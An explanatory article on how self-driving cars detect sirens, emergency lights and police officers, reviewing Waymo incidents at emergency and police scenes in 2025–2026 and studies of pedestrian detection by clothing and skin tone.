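Microphones are less established in cars than cameras, lidar and radar. *The Hearing Car*, a project page from the German research institute Fraunhofer IDMT, describes the perception of outside sounds as lacking even in automated driving. Waymo was working on detecting these sounds by 2017. *Recognizing the sights and sounds of emergency vehicles* describes how the company worked with the police and fire departments of Chandler, Arizona, to record sirens at different speeds, distances and angles. Waymo claimed that its new minivans could detect sounds from twice as far away as its earlier cars, but did not give the distance.

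Recognising a siren is the easier part of the task, because its pitch rises and falls in a regular pattern that software can learn. To find the direction, the software compares when the sound reaches different microphones. The delay between two of them is

delay = spacing × cos(angle) ÷ speed of sound

where the angle is measured from the line that joins them. Take two microphones one metre apart, one behind the other on the roof. Sound travels at about 343 metres per second, so a siren straight ahead reaches the front microphone 2.9 milliseconds before the rear one. At 45 degrees the delay is 2.1 milliseconds, and a siren directly to the side reaches both together. The delay is the same whether the siren is on the left or the right, so these two microphones cannot tell the sides apart by timing alone. An array with microphones in other positions can.

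*Emergency Vehicles Audio Detection and Localization in Autonomous Driving* (Sun et al., 2021) describes a system that uses two inexpensive microphones and machine learning to detect and locate sirens. At distances of 10 to 50 metres, it detected 99.16 percent of sirens, with a median error of 9.64 degrees in direction and 9.3 metres in distance. At 50 metres, the median error in direction places the vehicle about 8 metres to one side of its true position. This may be accurate enough to tell which street the vehicle is on, but not which lane. The mean error in direction was 19.18 degrees, about twice the median, so some estimates must have been much less accurate.

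Eoin King, an acoustics researcher at the University of Hartford, tested two rows of four microphones on a mobile robot. His system recognised sirens in test recordings with 99.5 percent accuracy, but he found that reflections from buildings made them harder to locate. When a corner building blocks the direct path, much of the sound reaching the car has bounced off other walls, and the strongest signal may come from the wrong direction. At a junction like Turk and Polk, a car might detect a nearby emergency vehicle but be unable to determine which street it was on.

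Siren detectors that score well on recordings may not do as well on city streets. Nayak, Rathinam and Gopalswamy (2020) reported in *Response of Autonomous Vehicles to Emergency Response Vehicles (RAVEV)* that urban noise caused many false alarms and missed sirens in their preliminary work on sound. Their study, part of a university research programme called Safe-D that was funded by the US Department of Transportation, concentrated on cameras instead.

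### Lights, shape and markings

A flashing light is off for part of each cycle, so a single image may show no light. Software can check several images for a regular flash, but this takes time. The light in the Ben-Gurion University experiment flashed about 1.3 times per second, so two full cycles took about 1.5 seconds. In the junction example, the robotaxi has the fire engine in view for only about 1.1 seconds before the collision. Real fire engines carry several lights, and software can respond to a single image in which any of them is lit. It may then confuse a red emergency light with a brake light. Nayak and colleagues suggest reducing this problem by checking where the light is on the vehicle.

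Shape and markings help self-driving cars identify large emergency vehicles. Lidar can measure the height and length of a fire engine in the dark, and a camera can pick out its stripes and lettering. But shape and markings don't show whether the engine is responding to an emergency, since they are the same when it is returning to its station.

The Safe-D team tested how well software could use a camera to tell emergency vehicles from ordinary ones. Scheduling time with emergency crews was difficult, so the researchers bought emergency lights and fitted them to personal cars. They trained several classifiers on 1,000 images and tested them on 350. The table gives the best accuracy for each kind of information.

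| Information the classifier used | Best accuracy |
|---|---|
| Amount of each colour in the image | 99.75% |
| Direction of edges in the image | 99.51% |
| The image itself | 98.57% |
| Size and position of red and blue patches | 94.82% |

The team chose the third option, a neural network, for its test car because calculating the colours or edges took around a second. The network had 96.89 percent precision and 97.35 percent recall.

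Surprisingly, the measurements in the last row did worse than a simple count of colours, even though the researchers had designed them to capture the lights. The other classifiers may have done better because they also learned the paint or background of particular cars. This would raise their scores if the same cars appeared in the training and test images, but it would not help the software recognise an unfamiliar police car. The report does not state whether the same cars appeared in both sets. The software was also poor at detecting and tracking vehicles of any kind at night.

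In the project's first design, a detector labelled every vehicle in each image as an emergency vehicle or an ordinary one, and a tracker linked the results. If the lights were faint in one image, the label could change, and the tracker would then discard the vehicle's history and treat it as a new object, much as Uber's software did with Elaine Herzberg. The second design detected and tracked all vehicles as a single class, then used a separate classifier to decide which were emergency vehicles. A wrong label in one image no longer erased the track, and the team found that this design worked better.

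### Silent and unmarked vehicles

Emergency vehicles do not always provide every cue. The table shows what remains in four common situations.

| Situation | Siren | Lights | Shape and markings |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fire engine behind a corner building, siren on | Audible, direction uncertain | Hidden | Hidden |
| Marked police car, lights on, siren off | None | Visible | Visible |
| Unmarked police car, lights on, siren off | None | Visible | Those of an ordinary car |
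| Unmarked police car, lights and siren off | None | None | Those of an ordinary car |

In the last situation, other drivers cannot recognise the police car either, and have no special duty to give way. The third situation is harder because the driver may have that duty, and the lights are the only evidence of it. Texas law, which the Safe-D report quotes, requires drivers to yield to a police vehicle lawfully using only its lights or only its siren, and to other emergency vehicles when they use both.

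Waymo included a few undercover vehicles in its Chandler recordings, but its post gives no results for them. Unmarked cars often have lights behind the windscreen or grille, smaller and lower than a roof bar. A detector that has learned to detect lights on the roof could miss these.

A driving system therefore has to combine its sensors without depending on any one of them. Waymo's cars use microphones, cameras, lidar and radar to recognise lights and sirens, according to Mawn (2025) in the *Atlanta Journal-Constitution*. Microphones can pick up a siren early and give its rough direction, cameras can look there for flashing lights, and lidar and radar can measure the vehicle's position and speed. Software that required both a siren and lights would fail to yield to a silent police car, but if either were enough, the car would sometimes pull over for a siren two streets away or for a tow truck's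 lights. A reasonable compromise is to slow down on weak evidence and pull over only on strong evidence, since slowing for a false alarm does little harm.

### Predicting the path and finding a place to yield

Once the car has recognised an emergency vehicle, it must predict where that vehicle will go. Prediction software usually assumes that a vehicle will stay in its lane and stop at a red light, but a fire engine on a call may do neither. According to Cruise, its car had classified the fire engine correctly but still had difficulty because the engine was on the wrong side of the road.

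A patent application reposted as longform.social's *Autonomous Vehicle Driving Path Selection in the Presence of Emergency Vehicle Sounds* (2025) describes software that uses a siren recording to map the places where the emergency vehicle might be. It can also map the vehicle's possible velocities. The software then uses these maps in simulations to choose the car's own path. Considering several possible positions is useful when the siren is behind a building, because a single estimate could be badly wrong. The application is not evidence that the design works or that any car on the road uses it.

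The right response also depends on which direction the emergency vehicle is coming from. Waymo wrote in 2017 that its cars might pull over for an emergency vehicle behind them but yield at a junction if the siren was ahead. Texas law requires drivers to move to the right-hand edge of the road, clear of any junction, and stop until the vehicle has passed. In heavy traffic there may be no space at the edge, and a car that stops where it is can block the only way through. A human driver might creep through a red light or mount the kerb to make room. A robotaxi can do this only if its designers have allowed it to break ordinary traffic rules and it can judge when doing so is safe.

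Responding to an emergency vehicle is much easier on an empty road, as in the Safe-D team's road test. A self-driving car travelled in a straight line at 30 mph on a Texas A&M University campus, followed by a second car. When the second car switched on its emergency lights, the test car detected them, slowed down, moved one lane to the right and stopped. It strayed at most about 55 centimetres from its planned path. But the team had chosen the manoeuvre in advance and left obstacle avoidance for later work, so the car did not have to find a gap in traffic or decide whether stopping was the right response.

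### Waymo cars in Atlanta and Austin

Two videos from 2026 show Waymo robotaxis failing to make way for emergency vehicles. In Atlanta, a robotaxi did not move aside for a police car behind it with its lights and siren on, according to Guessing Headlights' *Police Sirens Weren’t Enough*. In Austin on 14 September, an empty Waymo blocked a fire engine that had its lights flashing and was trying to turn into a hotel driveway. A hotel guest filmed the incident, and the AutoSpies report on it includes no explanation from Waymo.

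The footage does not show whether detection or planning failed in either case. The cars may not have recognised the emergency vehicles, or they may have recognised them but found no path their software allowed. They may also have responded as designed, but in the wrong circumstances. According to the Atlanta police instructions reported in Hoodline's *Atlanta cops get six page playbook for reining in Waymo robotaxis* (2026), a Waymo should respond to flashing emergency lights by stopping at the side of the road, unlocking its doors and opening its windows so that an officer can speak to Waymo's staff. This is correct for a traffic stop, but if the police car only needs to get past, a robotaxi that stops and waits for an officer will stay in its way.

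The Austin driveway case is similar. Stopping until an emergency vehicle has passed works when that vehicle is continuing along the road, but not when the car is standing where it needs to go. The robotaxi would have had to infer from the fire engine's position and turning movement that the engine needed to enter the driveway, and then move out of the way.

After one of its cars blocked an ambulance in Austin in March 2026, Waymo told CBS News that the car had immediately begun a U-turn to clear the way (*Viral Austin video renews concerns over self‑driving cars in emergencies*). If so, the car had recognised that it needed to move, but it was still in the road when a police officer got in and drove it away.

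## Robotaxis at police and emergency scenes, 2025 to 2026

Police sometimes need a self-driving car to stay behind them instead of moving out of their way. On 6 November 2026, California Highway Patrol (CHP) officers were holding back traffic on northbound Interstate 280 in San Francisco when a driverless Waymo tried to get past their patrol cars. This is the clearest recent case of a robotaxi treating police vehicles as ordinary traffic.

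### The traffic break on I-280

The officers were conducting a traffic break, in which patrol cars slow or hold the traffic behind them so that the road ahead empties. CHP told NBC Bay Area that they were doing this to clear debris, according to Police1's *Driverless Waymo tries to pass CHP traffic break*. Jalopnik's *Waymo Encounters Police Blockade And Speeds Right By* mentions a construction vehicle ahead, with workers standing on the freeway. A car that got through could have reached the workers at high speed.

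A passenger in the first row of traffic filmed the encounter, but reports disagree about whether the other cars were moving. *A Waymo Robotaxi Tried To Pass Police Cars. It Didn't Go Well* (Potter) describes a stopped line of cars, with the Waymo edging towards an opening and then hesitating. Jalopnik describes two patrol cars weaving to slow the traffic while the Waymo tried to speed past in the left lane. *Waymos Get Kicked Off California Freeways Again After Viral Incident on I-280* (Barmann, 2026) gives much the same account as Jalopnik.

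The traffic was probably still moving when the encounter began. CHP said its officers had slowed the traffic, and a patrol car can't weave while standing still. The summary above Potter's own article also calls the manoeuvre a "moving blockade". The line may have stopped later, since officers in a traffic break can slow traffic first and then hold it. The most likely sequence is:

1. Two patrol cars weaved across the lanes, and the traffic behind them slowed.
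2. The Waymo came up from behind and passed the slowed cars in the left lane.
3. It drew close to a patrol car and tried to pass.
4. An officer swerved into its path. The Waymo tried to go round, and several officers used their cars to block it.
5. The Waymo stayed back with the other traffic.

The Waymo switched on its turn signal at some point while trying to pass, according to Maxwell (2026) in *Waymo Tailgates, Tries to Pass CHP Blockade In SF*. These reports do not give the car's speed, and some copies of the video are unreliable for judging it. Richman, in *San Francisco Waymo Tries to Pass CHP Cars Holding Back Freeway Traffic*, notes that a Reddit user who reposted the footage labelled it as sped up.

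### What the car may have got wrong

Several errors could explain this behaviour. The software may not have recognised the patrol cars as police vehicles. It may have recognised them but failed to infer that they had closed the road ahead, which would be a scene misreading. Or it may have detected the closure, and the planner may still have produced a path past the patrol cars.

The public accounts of this event and the three below do not include perception logs, so the explanations are inferred from what each car did. On I-280, the Waymo tried to steer around the patrol cars and did not hit them, so it must have detected them as objects for most of the encounter.

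If the software took the patrol cars for ordinary vehicles, a pass may have looked safe. Suppose one patrol car weaves across four lanes, each 3.6 metres wide, moving sideways at 1.5 metres per second. Each time it leaves the left lane, that lane is clear for about 10 seconds. A car travelling 20 mph faster needs about 4.5 seconds to go from 20 metres behind the patrol car to 10 metres in front of it, so a planner that checked only for gaps would find one. The second patrol car on I-280 would have shortened the gaps, but the officers still had to swerve to close them.

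The software needed to recognise the patrol cars as police and also interpret their weaving and the slow traffic behind them, because drivers can lawfully pass a police car on a freeway in normal conditions.

Flashing lights would have made the officers' intention clearer. AutoSpies' *WATCH! BAD BOYS, BAD BOYS! Waymo Tries To EVADE Police* states that the patrol cars' lights were on, but the other reports do not confirm this, and Barmann asks whether a Waymo can recognise police without flashing lights. Waymo designs its cars to respond to such lights, so a failure to recognise the patrol cars would be more surprising if the lights were on.

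A planning error is also possible. Waymo recalled its fleet in June 2026 after its cars drove into freeway construction zones. Freedom Bunker's *Waymo Pulls Robotaxis Off Freeways Nationwide* (2026) quotes the recall filing, which attributes these failures to software that gave too much priority to avoiding other hazards, failed to recognise the construction zone, or both. On I-280, the planner might have treated the slow traffic as a hazard to get away from. But the filing concerns construction zones and predates the traffic break, so it cannot show what happened there.

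Waymo updated its software before its cars returned to freeways that summer. Barmann reports that the update included "advanced scene recognition". The company presented it as an improvement around construction zones, which may explain why it did not prevent the attempt to pass the police.

The car eventually complied, but that is little evidence that its software recognised that the officers wanted it to stay back. It may simply have had no gaps left to drive through.

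California's DMV cited the event when it barred Waymo's driverless cars from freeways that month. A DMV spokesman told KQED that the car "appeared to attempt to bypass" the traffic break (*'Hazard to Public Safety'*, 2026). Waymo had not replied to NBC Bay Area when the station ran its story. In a later statement, quoted in CBS News' *California DMV blocks Waymo robotaxis from freeways after construction zone incidents*, Waymo mentioned the construction-zone incidents on US Route 101 but not the traffic break.

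### The Los Angeles felony stop

In a case reported in December 2025, a Waymo carrying passengers drove through a junction in Los Angeles where police were arresting a pickup truck driver at gunpoint. Jalopnik's *Waymo Robotaxi Casually Cruises Through Felony Stop In Progress* describes a video of the incident. Police cars with flashing lights had blocked the far side of the junction, and the truck's driver was already on the ground. The Waymo turned left at the end of a yellow light and drove past the truck. It then slowed almost to a stop and briefly signalled right. Officers shouted for it to keep moving, and it eventually drove away.

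Waymo said the encounter lasted barely 15 seconds. It called the event unusual and said it learned from such cases, but did not explain what the car had detected. Police said the car's presence had not affected their tactics. They closed the junction afterwards, which they described as routine.

The car may not have recognised the police before it turned, or it may have recognised their cars but treated only the far side of the junction as closed, since the route to the left was physically open. A human driver would probably have understood that the whole junction was unsafe.

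Jalopnik suggests that the car was trying to pull over when it slowed and signalled. If so, it had recognised the emergency lights and begun the response that Waymo designed for a traffic stop, even though it was beside an armed arrest. The best explanation would then be that it misread the scene. But the video doesn't rule out that the car may have slowed for the truck or for the man on the ground. The car avoided the truck, so it had probably detected at least that obstacle.

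Jalopnik calls the arrest an "edge case" and points out that a police car parked across the turn would have stopped the Waymo. But relying on that would require officers to block every route a robotaxi might take when they have more urgent work. A junction full of police cars is a strong warning to a human driver, even when one lane is open.

### The blocked ambulance in Austin

In March 2026, a Waymo blocked an ambulance responding to a deadly shooting on West Sixth Street. CBS News describes a video of the car inching forward without clearing the road. An officer then appears to speak to the company through the car's external speaker system before he gets in and drives it away.

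Waymo's explanation that the car was making a U-turn is compatible with this, because a U-turn on a crowded street may begin with small movements. If the explanation is correct, the main error was in planning. A car partway through a U-turn can block more of the road than one standing in its lane. For example, if the road were 7 metres wide, a 4.7-metre car standing across it would leave 2.3 metres, too little for an ambulance 2.5 metres wide. The best manoeuvre would have depended on the space available.

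Without Waymo's explanation, the video could equally show a car that detected the ambulance but did not understand that the ambulance needed to pass, or one that did not recognise it as an ambulance.

The delay was probably brief. Robert Luckritz, chief of Austin-Travis County's emergency medical service, said crews reached the scene within 57 seconds and that he did not think the robotaxi had affected patients' outcomes.

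### The police tape in Phoenix

On 20 November 2026, a driverless Waymo car entered a crash scene in Phoenix, a few days after the company had withdrawn its driverless cars from freeways. FOX 10 Phoenix's *Video shows Waymo car cross police tape in Phoenix* gives two accounts of the incident. In the station's account, the car drove through police tape and got stuck in the junction. An officer there called Waymo's support staff, who guided the car out remotely.

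Waymo said the empty car was trying to turn right and had stopped when an officer strung tape from a traffic pole to the rear bumper of a police SUV. The tape came loose and fell in front of the car, which then inched forward. The officer stepped in front of it and signalled for it to stop, and it did. After the officer contacted support, the car backed up and left by another route.

If Waymo is right, the car probably treated the tape as only a physical barrier, so the way seemed open once the tape fell. A driver who had watched the officer put up the tape would have known that the crash scene was still closed. The car may have detected the tape, the SUV and the officer correctly without recognizing that together they meant the scene was closed.

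Another possibility under the station's account is that the car did not detect the tape. Tape is thin and can sag or twist in the wind. If a lidar's beams are 0.2 degrees apart vertically, they are about 10 centimetres apart at 30 metres, so a strip of tape 7.5 centimetres wide could fall between two of them. The camera would then have to identify the tape by colour and shape, at night and possibly against flashing lights. This explanation is less convincing if the car stopped close to the tape, as Waymo's account suggests.

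Waymo could resolve the disagreement by publishing the car's recording. Its assurances have not always matched other evidence, according to William White, a police lieutenant in Austin. In the Police Executive Research Forum's *The Future of Autonomous Vehicles and Policing* (2025), White said that Waymo had reviewed its video of one reported incident and concluded that the car had operated within its parameters. He then found an officer's body-camera footage that, in his view, showed the car breaking the law. He said the company had not shown Austin's police any video.

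### The changing meaning of a patrol car

An object detector can learn to recognize a police car from labelled images, but the robotaxi's correct response depends on where the police car is and what its driver wants.

| What the patrol car is doing | What it usually means | What another driver should do |
|---|---|---|
| Standing on the shoulder behind a stopped car | Police have stopped someone else | Slow down, leave room and pass |
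| Coming up behind with lights and siren on | It needs to get past | Move aside |
| Staying close behind with lights on | Police want this driver to stop | Pull over and wait |
| Weaving across the lanes ahead | Police are holding back traffic | Slow down and stay behind |
| Standing across the road | The road is closed | Stop or turn back |

When a patrol car comes up behind a driver, it can be unclear at first whether the officer wants to pass or wants the driver to stop. TTNews' 2019 article *First Responders Work With Developers to ‘Teach’ Self-Driving Cars to Pull Over* describes how Ford's engineers rode with a Michigan state trooper, Ken Monroe, to learn how a car could distinguish the two situations. The best cue they found was how long the patrol car stayed behind. This is useful on an open road, but waiting for that cue delays the car's response to the officer.

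That ambiguity makes a May 2026 incident hard to interpret. Elliot Slade, a passenger in a Waymo that had driven through cones into a freeway construction zone, said a patrol car chased the Waymo while someone shouted for it to stop. ABC7's *California passenger stuck inside self-driving Waymo car through construction zone* reports that the car left the freeway and entered a residential area. It may have been looking for a safe place to pull over, or continuing on its route without responding to the police.

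Treating a patrol car as ordinary traffic can sometimes turn out well. TTNews also describes how, in 2018, California police stopped a Tesla whose driver did not react to their lights and sirens. An officer pulled in front of the car, which appeared to be using Autopilot, and slowed down until both vehicles stopped. A system that keeps its lane and slows for the vehicle ahead can respond correctly without recognising the police. The Waymo on I-280 could change lanes by itself, so it could also overtake a slow patrol car.

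Officers also sometimes tell drivers to do what road rules normally forbid. After a fire closed I-280 in August 2025, a CHP officer got permission from Waymo's dispatchers to take control of one of its cars, then drove it the wrong way off the freeway. The car was not driving itself at the time, according to the CHP spokesperson quoted in The Almanac's *officer steers wayward waymo to safety after highway fire* (2025). A self-driving car could not have followed this route if its software never allowed driving against traffic, but allowing it too readily would be dangerous.

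Temporary barriers also vary. Police can tie tape to a pole, a tree or a bumper, at any height and across one lane or a whole street. Road flares are small lights on the ground, and a driver has to infer the closed area from their arrangement. Even when a detector identifies each item, other software must work out which part of the road the officers have closed.

Zachary Doerzaph, who directs an automotive research centre at Virginia Tech, told TTNews that "edge cases" is a misleading term for such scenes, because the country has thousands of construction zones, crash sites and officers in junctions at any moment. He thought pulling over for lights and sirens, which are meant to attract attention, would be easier for self-driving cars than responding to officers on foot.

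### Officers and hand signals

TTNews also reports that a Waymo spokeswoman, Alexis Georgeson, said the company's cars could tell police officers from civilians in the road and obey the officers' hand signals. She said the cars would respond "based on recognition that it is a police officer".

Waymo supported this with a recording from Tempe in January 2019 and an image of what its software perceived. A power outage had turned off the traffic lights, and an officer was directing traffic. A Waymo minivan stopped, waited for the other vehicles and went ahead when the officer waved it through. The recording shows that the system could handle at least one such scene, but not how often it succeeded.

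To follow a hand signal, a self-driving car must first detect a person and recognise from clothing, equipment or position that they have authority to direct traffic. It then has to track their arms over several images, because a raised hand and the start of a wave can look the same in a single image. It must also decide who the signal is for, since an officer facing one street with an outstretched arm may be stopping those drivers while waving others through from the side. Finally, it must follow the signal even when it conflicts with the traffic light or the usual right of way.

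An error at any step can lead to the wrong response. John Leonard, a roboticist at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, recorded a Boston officer stepping into a junction to stop traffic so that pedestrians could cross against the light. A car that detected the officer but obeyed its green light would have driven towards the people crossing. Leonard, who also worked on automated driving at the Toyota Research Institute, said such situations were a large part of why driverless cars would arrive more slowly than many companies predicted.

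A TikTok video from the Bay Area may show this conflict. In it, a Waymo with a green arrow appears to turn left while officers are directing traffic. BroBible's *California Driver Films Waymo Trying To Make A Left Turn* interprets this as the car ignoring the officers, but the video alone does not show whether the car recognised them or what they had signalled to it.

Police officials interviewed by PERF in 2025 gave stronger evidence against Waymo's claim. Nicole Jones, a deputy chief in San Francisco, said the cars had "tremendous trouble dealing with human traffic control". She said that when motorcycle officers stopped traffic for a motorcade, a Waymo stopped, then drove around one of them and into the motorcade's lane. The car had evidently detected the officer, since it stopped and steered round him. It may have classified him as an ordinary motorcyclist blocking the road, or identified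 him as police but not recognised that he was directing it to stay there.

White, in Austin, described an "inconsistent response to traffic control", especially with mounted officers. A mounted officer has a different outline from one on foot, which might make recognition harder, though PERF reports no test of this. The word "inconsistent" suggests that the cars sometimes respond correctly. The officials' accounts therefore do not show that Waymo made up the ability, but they contradict any claim that it is reliable.

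The four events test the claim less directly. On I-280, the officers used their vehicles, not hand signals. In Los Angeles, officers shouted, and it is unclear whether the Waymo moved on in response. In Austin, an officer took over the driving. The only reported hand signal was in Phoenix, where Waymo says its car obeyed. But the officer was also standing in front of the car, which should stop for anyone in its path. In a better test, an officer at the roadside would signal a car to stop while the lane ahead was clear, and a civilian would make the same gesture for comparison.

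Since Georgeson made her claim, Waymo has also added the vision-language model that gives its driving software hints about unfamiliar scenes. The model is slow, but its slowness alone is unlikely to explain the attempt to pass on I-280. According to AutoSpies, the video is about 20 seconds long. That should have been enough time for a useful hint unless the model was very slow. Waymo has not said whether the model was running, what it produced or whether the planner used its output.

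### Complaints that performance has slipped back

Officials in Austin and San Francisco complained to NHTSA at a private meeting in spring 2026 that Waymo's handling of emergencies had worsened. Jalopnik's *Waymo's Confusion Around Emergency Vehicles Is Only Getting Worse* summarises a WIRED article on the meeting. Mary Ellen Carroll, who runs San Francisco's Department of Emergency Management, said officials were seeing "backsliding of some things that had been improved upon".

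Officials complained that the cars froze at emergencies and that it could take up to three minutes to reach Waymo's staff. In one San Francisco incident, an operator waited 53 minutes on the company's emergency line. During a power outage in the city in December 2025, more than a thousand Waymos stopped. Most moved again after a few minutes, but people had to remove 60 of them.

The officials PERF interviewed a year earlier, in 2025, listed many of the same problems but did not think the cars endangered the public more than human drivers did. Jones said that overall the companies were "doing a pretty good job". She and Carroll work for different departments, so the difference between their comments does not show that opinions changed, but it is consistent with the complaint that relations had worsened.

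A growing fleet could account for part of this. If a city has twice as many robotaxis and each causes a quarter fewer problems, its emergency crews still see 50 percent more incidents. But fleet growth would not explain why a fault that Waymo had corrected came back, as Carroll described. A software update can cause this if it improves one behaviour but makes another worse. For example, a car that moves more readily through confusing scenes will freeze less often but may be more likely to drive around an officer. It is not known whether this happened at Waymo, and Jalopnik's summary gives no incident rates to show how much performance changed.

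Waymo told WIRED that it had contacted San Francisco officials after the blocked-ambulance incident to set up clearer lines of communication. Jalopnik places the incident in San Francisco, but it happened in Austin, so it is unclear which city's officials Waymo contacted. In Jalopnik's account, Waymo did not address the complaint about the cars' driving. Better communication would help officers move a frozen robotaxi, but it would have done little on I-280, where CHP said it had no contact with Waymo and the officers had only seconds to block the car.

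## Which pedestrians are missed: tests of clothing, age and skin tone

Police officers and road workers who stand in traffic at night often wear reflective strips so that drivers notice them. In January 2025, the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), a research body funded by US insurers, published a track test in which three cars approached a dummy wearing similar strips. Two of the cars did not slow down. Other researchers have tested whether software misses children more often than adults, or dark-skinned people more often than light-skinned people.

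### The reflective-clothing test

Kidd and Spivey (2025) describe the IIHS test in *A case study of nighttime pedestrian automatic emergency braking performance*. They tested three small SUVs from 2023: a Honda CR-V, a Mazda CX-5 and a Subaru Forester. Each drove towards a crosswalk at 25 mph in the dark while an adult-sized dummy crossed in front of it, and the researchers measured how much the automatic emergency braking slowed the car before impact. All three braking systems used cameras, and two also used radar.

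The dummy wore black clothes, white clothes, black clothes with a reflective running jacket, or black clothes with reflective strips 3 centimetres wide on the limbs and joints. The jacket and strips were retroreflective, meaning they sent light back towards its source, here the car's headlights. The researchers also varied the lighting at the crosswalk from none to 20 lux, the level the US government recommends.

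The table shows the average speed reduction with low-beam headlights, as reported in IIHS's *High-visibility clothing may thwart pedestrian crash prevention sensors* (2025). A 100 percent reduction means the car stopped before reaching the dummy.

| Car | Crosswalk lighting | Black clothes | White clothes | Reflective jacket | Reflective strips |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Honda CR-V | None | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
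| Honda CR-V | 10 lux | 9% | 95% | 0% | 0% |
| Honda CR-V | 20 lux | 39% | 62% | 0% | 0% |
| Mazda CX-5 | None | 30% | 38% | 53% | 0% |
| Mazda CX-5 | 10 lux | 31% | 33% | 58% | 0% |
| Mazda CX-5 | 20 lux | 84% | 32% | 62% | 0% |
| Subaru Forester | None | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Subaru Forester | 10 lux | 100% | 100% | 100% | 82% |
| Subaru Forester | 20 lux | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% |

Across all trials, including a few with high beams, the Honda hit the dummy in 84 percent of 55 runs and the Mazda in 88 percent of 59. The Subaru hit it once in 53 runs.

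The effect of the strips is clearest at 20 lux, because the dummy wore the same black clothes with and without them. The Mazda slowed on average from 25 mph to about 4 mph without the strips, but hit the dummy at full speed with them. The Honda also went from some braking to none.

The strips have the opposite effect on human drivers, who can recognise someone walking from a few bright points that move with the wrists, knees and ankles, an ability known as biological motion perception. An object detector typically learns what a whole person looks like in an image. In headlights, the strips shine while the black cloth between them stays dark, so the camera may record separate bright bars. Kidd and Spivey suggest that the braking systems registered a "segmented form" instead of a complete person.

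That explanation is plausible but does not cover all the results. The jacket gave the dummy a large, unbroken bright torso, yet the Honda never braked for it. On an unlit road, the Mazda braked harder for the jacket than for black clothes, but at 20 lux it braked less hard for the jacket. More light did not always help, since the Honda did better with white clothes at 10 lux than at 20. The two cars' software evidently responded to different features of the image.

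The researchers recorded the cars' speed but not their detectors' output, so the test cannot show whether the systems missed the dummy or misclassified it. Only one of the three cars lacked radar, so at least one of the two that failed had radar. Cloth strips should not hide a body from radar, but a system that waits for the camera to confirm an obstacle, as Tesla's did in the Culver City crash, could still fail to brake.

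The test covered only three models, one speed and one adult dummy, with no more than three runs in each combination of conditions. Kidd and Spivey did not test for statistical significance, so small differences in the table may mean little. But the results for the strips were consistent. The Honda and the Mazda did not brake at any lighting level, and the Subaru's nearly perfect record shows that a production car of the same year could brake for a dummy wearing them.

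The results also raise doubts about how well ratings predict performance on the road. IIHS had given the Honda its "advanced" rating for avoiding pedestrians at night after tests with dummies in black shirts and blue trousers. Kidd and Spivey warn that standard dummies may encourage manufacturers to design software too narrowly. This concern applies to any braking standard that uses them.

### Safety clothing worn by road workers

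The dummy's strips resembled those on work clothing, but road workers usually wear them on bright orange or yellow fabric. That fabric might make the body's outline visible between the strips, so the IIHS result may not apply to a worker in full safety gear.

AAA, the American motoring organisation, tested this more directly in its *Pedestrian Automatic Emergency Braking Evaluation* (2025). It dressed a dummy in ANSI Class 3 clothing, the most visible class of safety wear under the main US standard, and drove four cars towards the dummy at 25 mph: a 2024 Honda Accord, a 2025 Toyota Camry, a 2025 Chevrolet Malibu and a 2025 Tesla Model 3.

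In daylight, the cars avoided the dummy in 95 percent of runs, so the clothing did no harm. At night, the effect ranged from better avoidance to "complete loss of detection", which AAA inferred from the warnings, braking and collisions it recorded. The night results suggest that fluorescent fabric does not solve the problem for every system, though they come from only four car models.

In a similar AAA test in 2019, no car avoided the dummy at night. In 2025, cars avoided it in 60 percent of runs. A study that IIHS cites found that pedestrian braking systems reduce pedestrian crashes by 27 percent overall but have almost no effect on dark roads. Nearly three-quarters of fatal pedestrian crashes in the United States happen in the dark.

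Neither test involved a robotaxi. Waymo's lidar works in the dark, but reflective clothing might distort its signals, as highly reflective signs can. A night test with officers and road workers in their usual work clothing would show whether it does.

### The first skin-tone study

Skin tone is harder to test on a track, so researchers have mostly used photographs of real streets. *Predictive Inequity in Object Detection* (Wilson, Hoffman and Morgenstern, 2019) was the first widely known attempt. It used BDD100K, a collection of driving images that the Ben-Gurion University team later used to make its artificial emergency lights.

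The team sorted pedestrians into two groups using the Fitzpatrick scale, which classifies skin into six types by how it reacts to sunlight. Types 1 to 3 are generally lighter than types 4 to 6. Many people appeared too small in the images to judge their skin tone reliably, so the researchers kept only those whose bounding box covered at least 10,000 pixels. This left 387 lighter-skinned and 100 darker-skinned people in the main test set.

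They then ran eight versions of two detectors, Faster R-CNN and Mask R-CNN, and compared average precision, a score from 0 to 100 that combines precision and recall over a range of thresholds. The result depended on how closely a detector's box had to match the box drawn by a human.

| Required overlap | Lighter-skinned people | Darker-skinned people | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| At least 50% | 92.0 | 91.4 | 0.6 points |
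| At least 75% | 67.1 | 55.9 | 11.2 points |

Overlap here means the area the two boxes share, divided by the total area they cover. If the detector's box contains the whole person but is a third larger in area than the box a human drew, the overlap is exactly 75 percent. A larger box fails the strict test even though the detector has found the person.

The large gap therefore mostly reflects how accurately the detectors drew their boxes. It does not show that they missed many more people with dark skin. An inaccurate box could still matter, since a car's software may use it to estimate distance, but this is a different error from failing to detect a pedestrian.

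The sample was also small. Wilson and colleagues calculated that a score based on 100 people was accurate only to within about 17 points, more than the gap they found. To confirm a true gap of 5 points, they would have needed about 12,000 lighter-skinned and 4,000 darker-skinned people. They argued that the result was probably real because it appeared in every model, with different training settings and in a larger set of images. This is somewhat reassuring, but the eight models were tested on the same 100 people, so their agreement doesn't show that those people were representative.

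### How the later study's skin-tone result changed

A larger study initially seemed to confirm the problem. In *Dark-Skin Individuals Are at More Risk on the Street* (2023), Li, Sarro and colleagues tested eight detectors on 8,311 street images. Four were general object detectors (YOLOX, RetinaNet, Faster R-CNN and Cascade R-CNN), and four were built specifically to find pedestrians (ALFNet, CSP, MGAN and PRNet).

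The first version reported that the detectors missed 38.6 percent of dark-skinned people and 31.1 percent of light-skinned people, a gap of 7.5 percentage points. A later version, renamed *Bias Behind the Wheel*, reported that they missed light-skinned people more often, by 0.44 points.

The table shows where the difference arose. The later figures combine that version's results for three levels of image contrast.

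| Detector | First version: light, dark | Later version: light, dark |
|---|---|---|
| YOLOX | 8.1%, 38.8% missed | 5.2%, 3.8% missed |
| RetinaNet | 10.8%, 38.8% | 8.3%, 4.4% |
| Faster R-CNN | 6.7%, 4.3% | 5.9%, 3.3% |
| Cascade R-CNN | 6.4%, 3.7% | 5.2%, 3.0% |
| Average of the four pedestrian detectors | 54.1%, 55.8% | 54.1%, 55.8% |
| Average of all eight | 31.1%, 38.6% | 30.1%, 29.7% |

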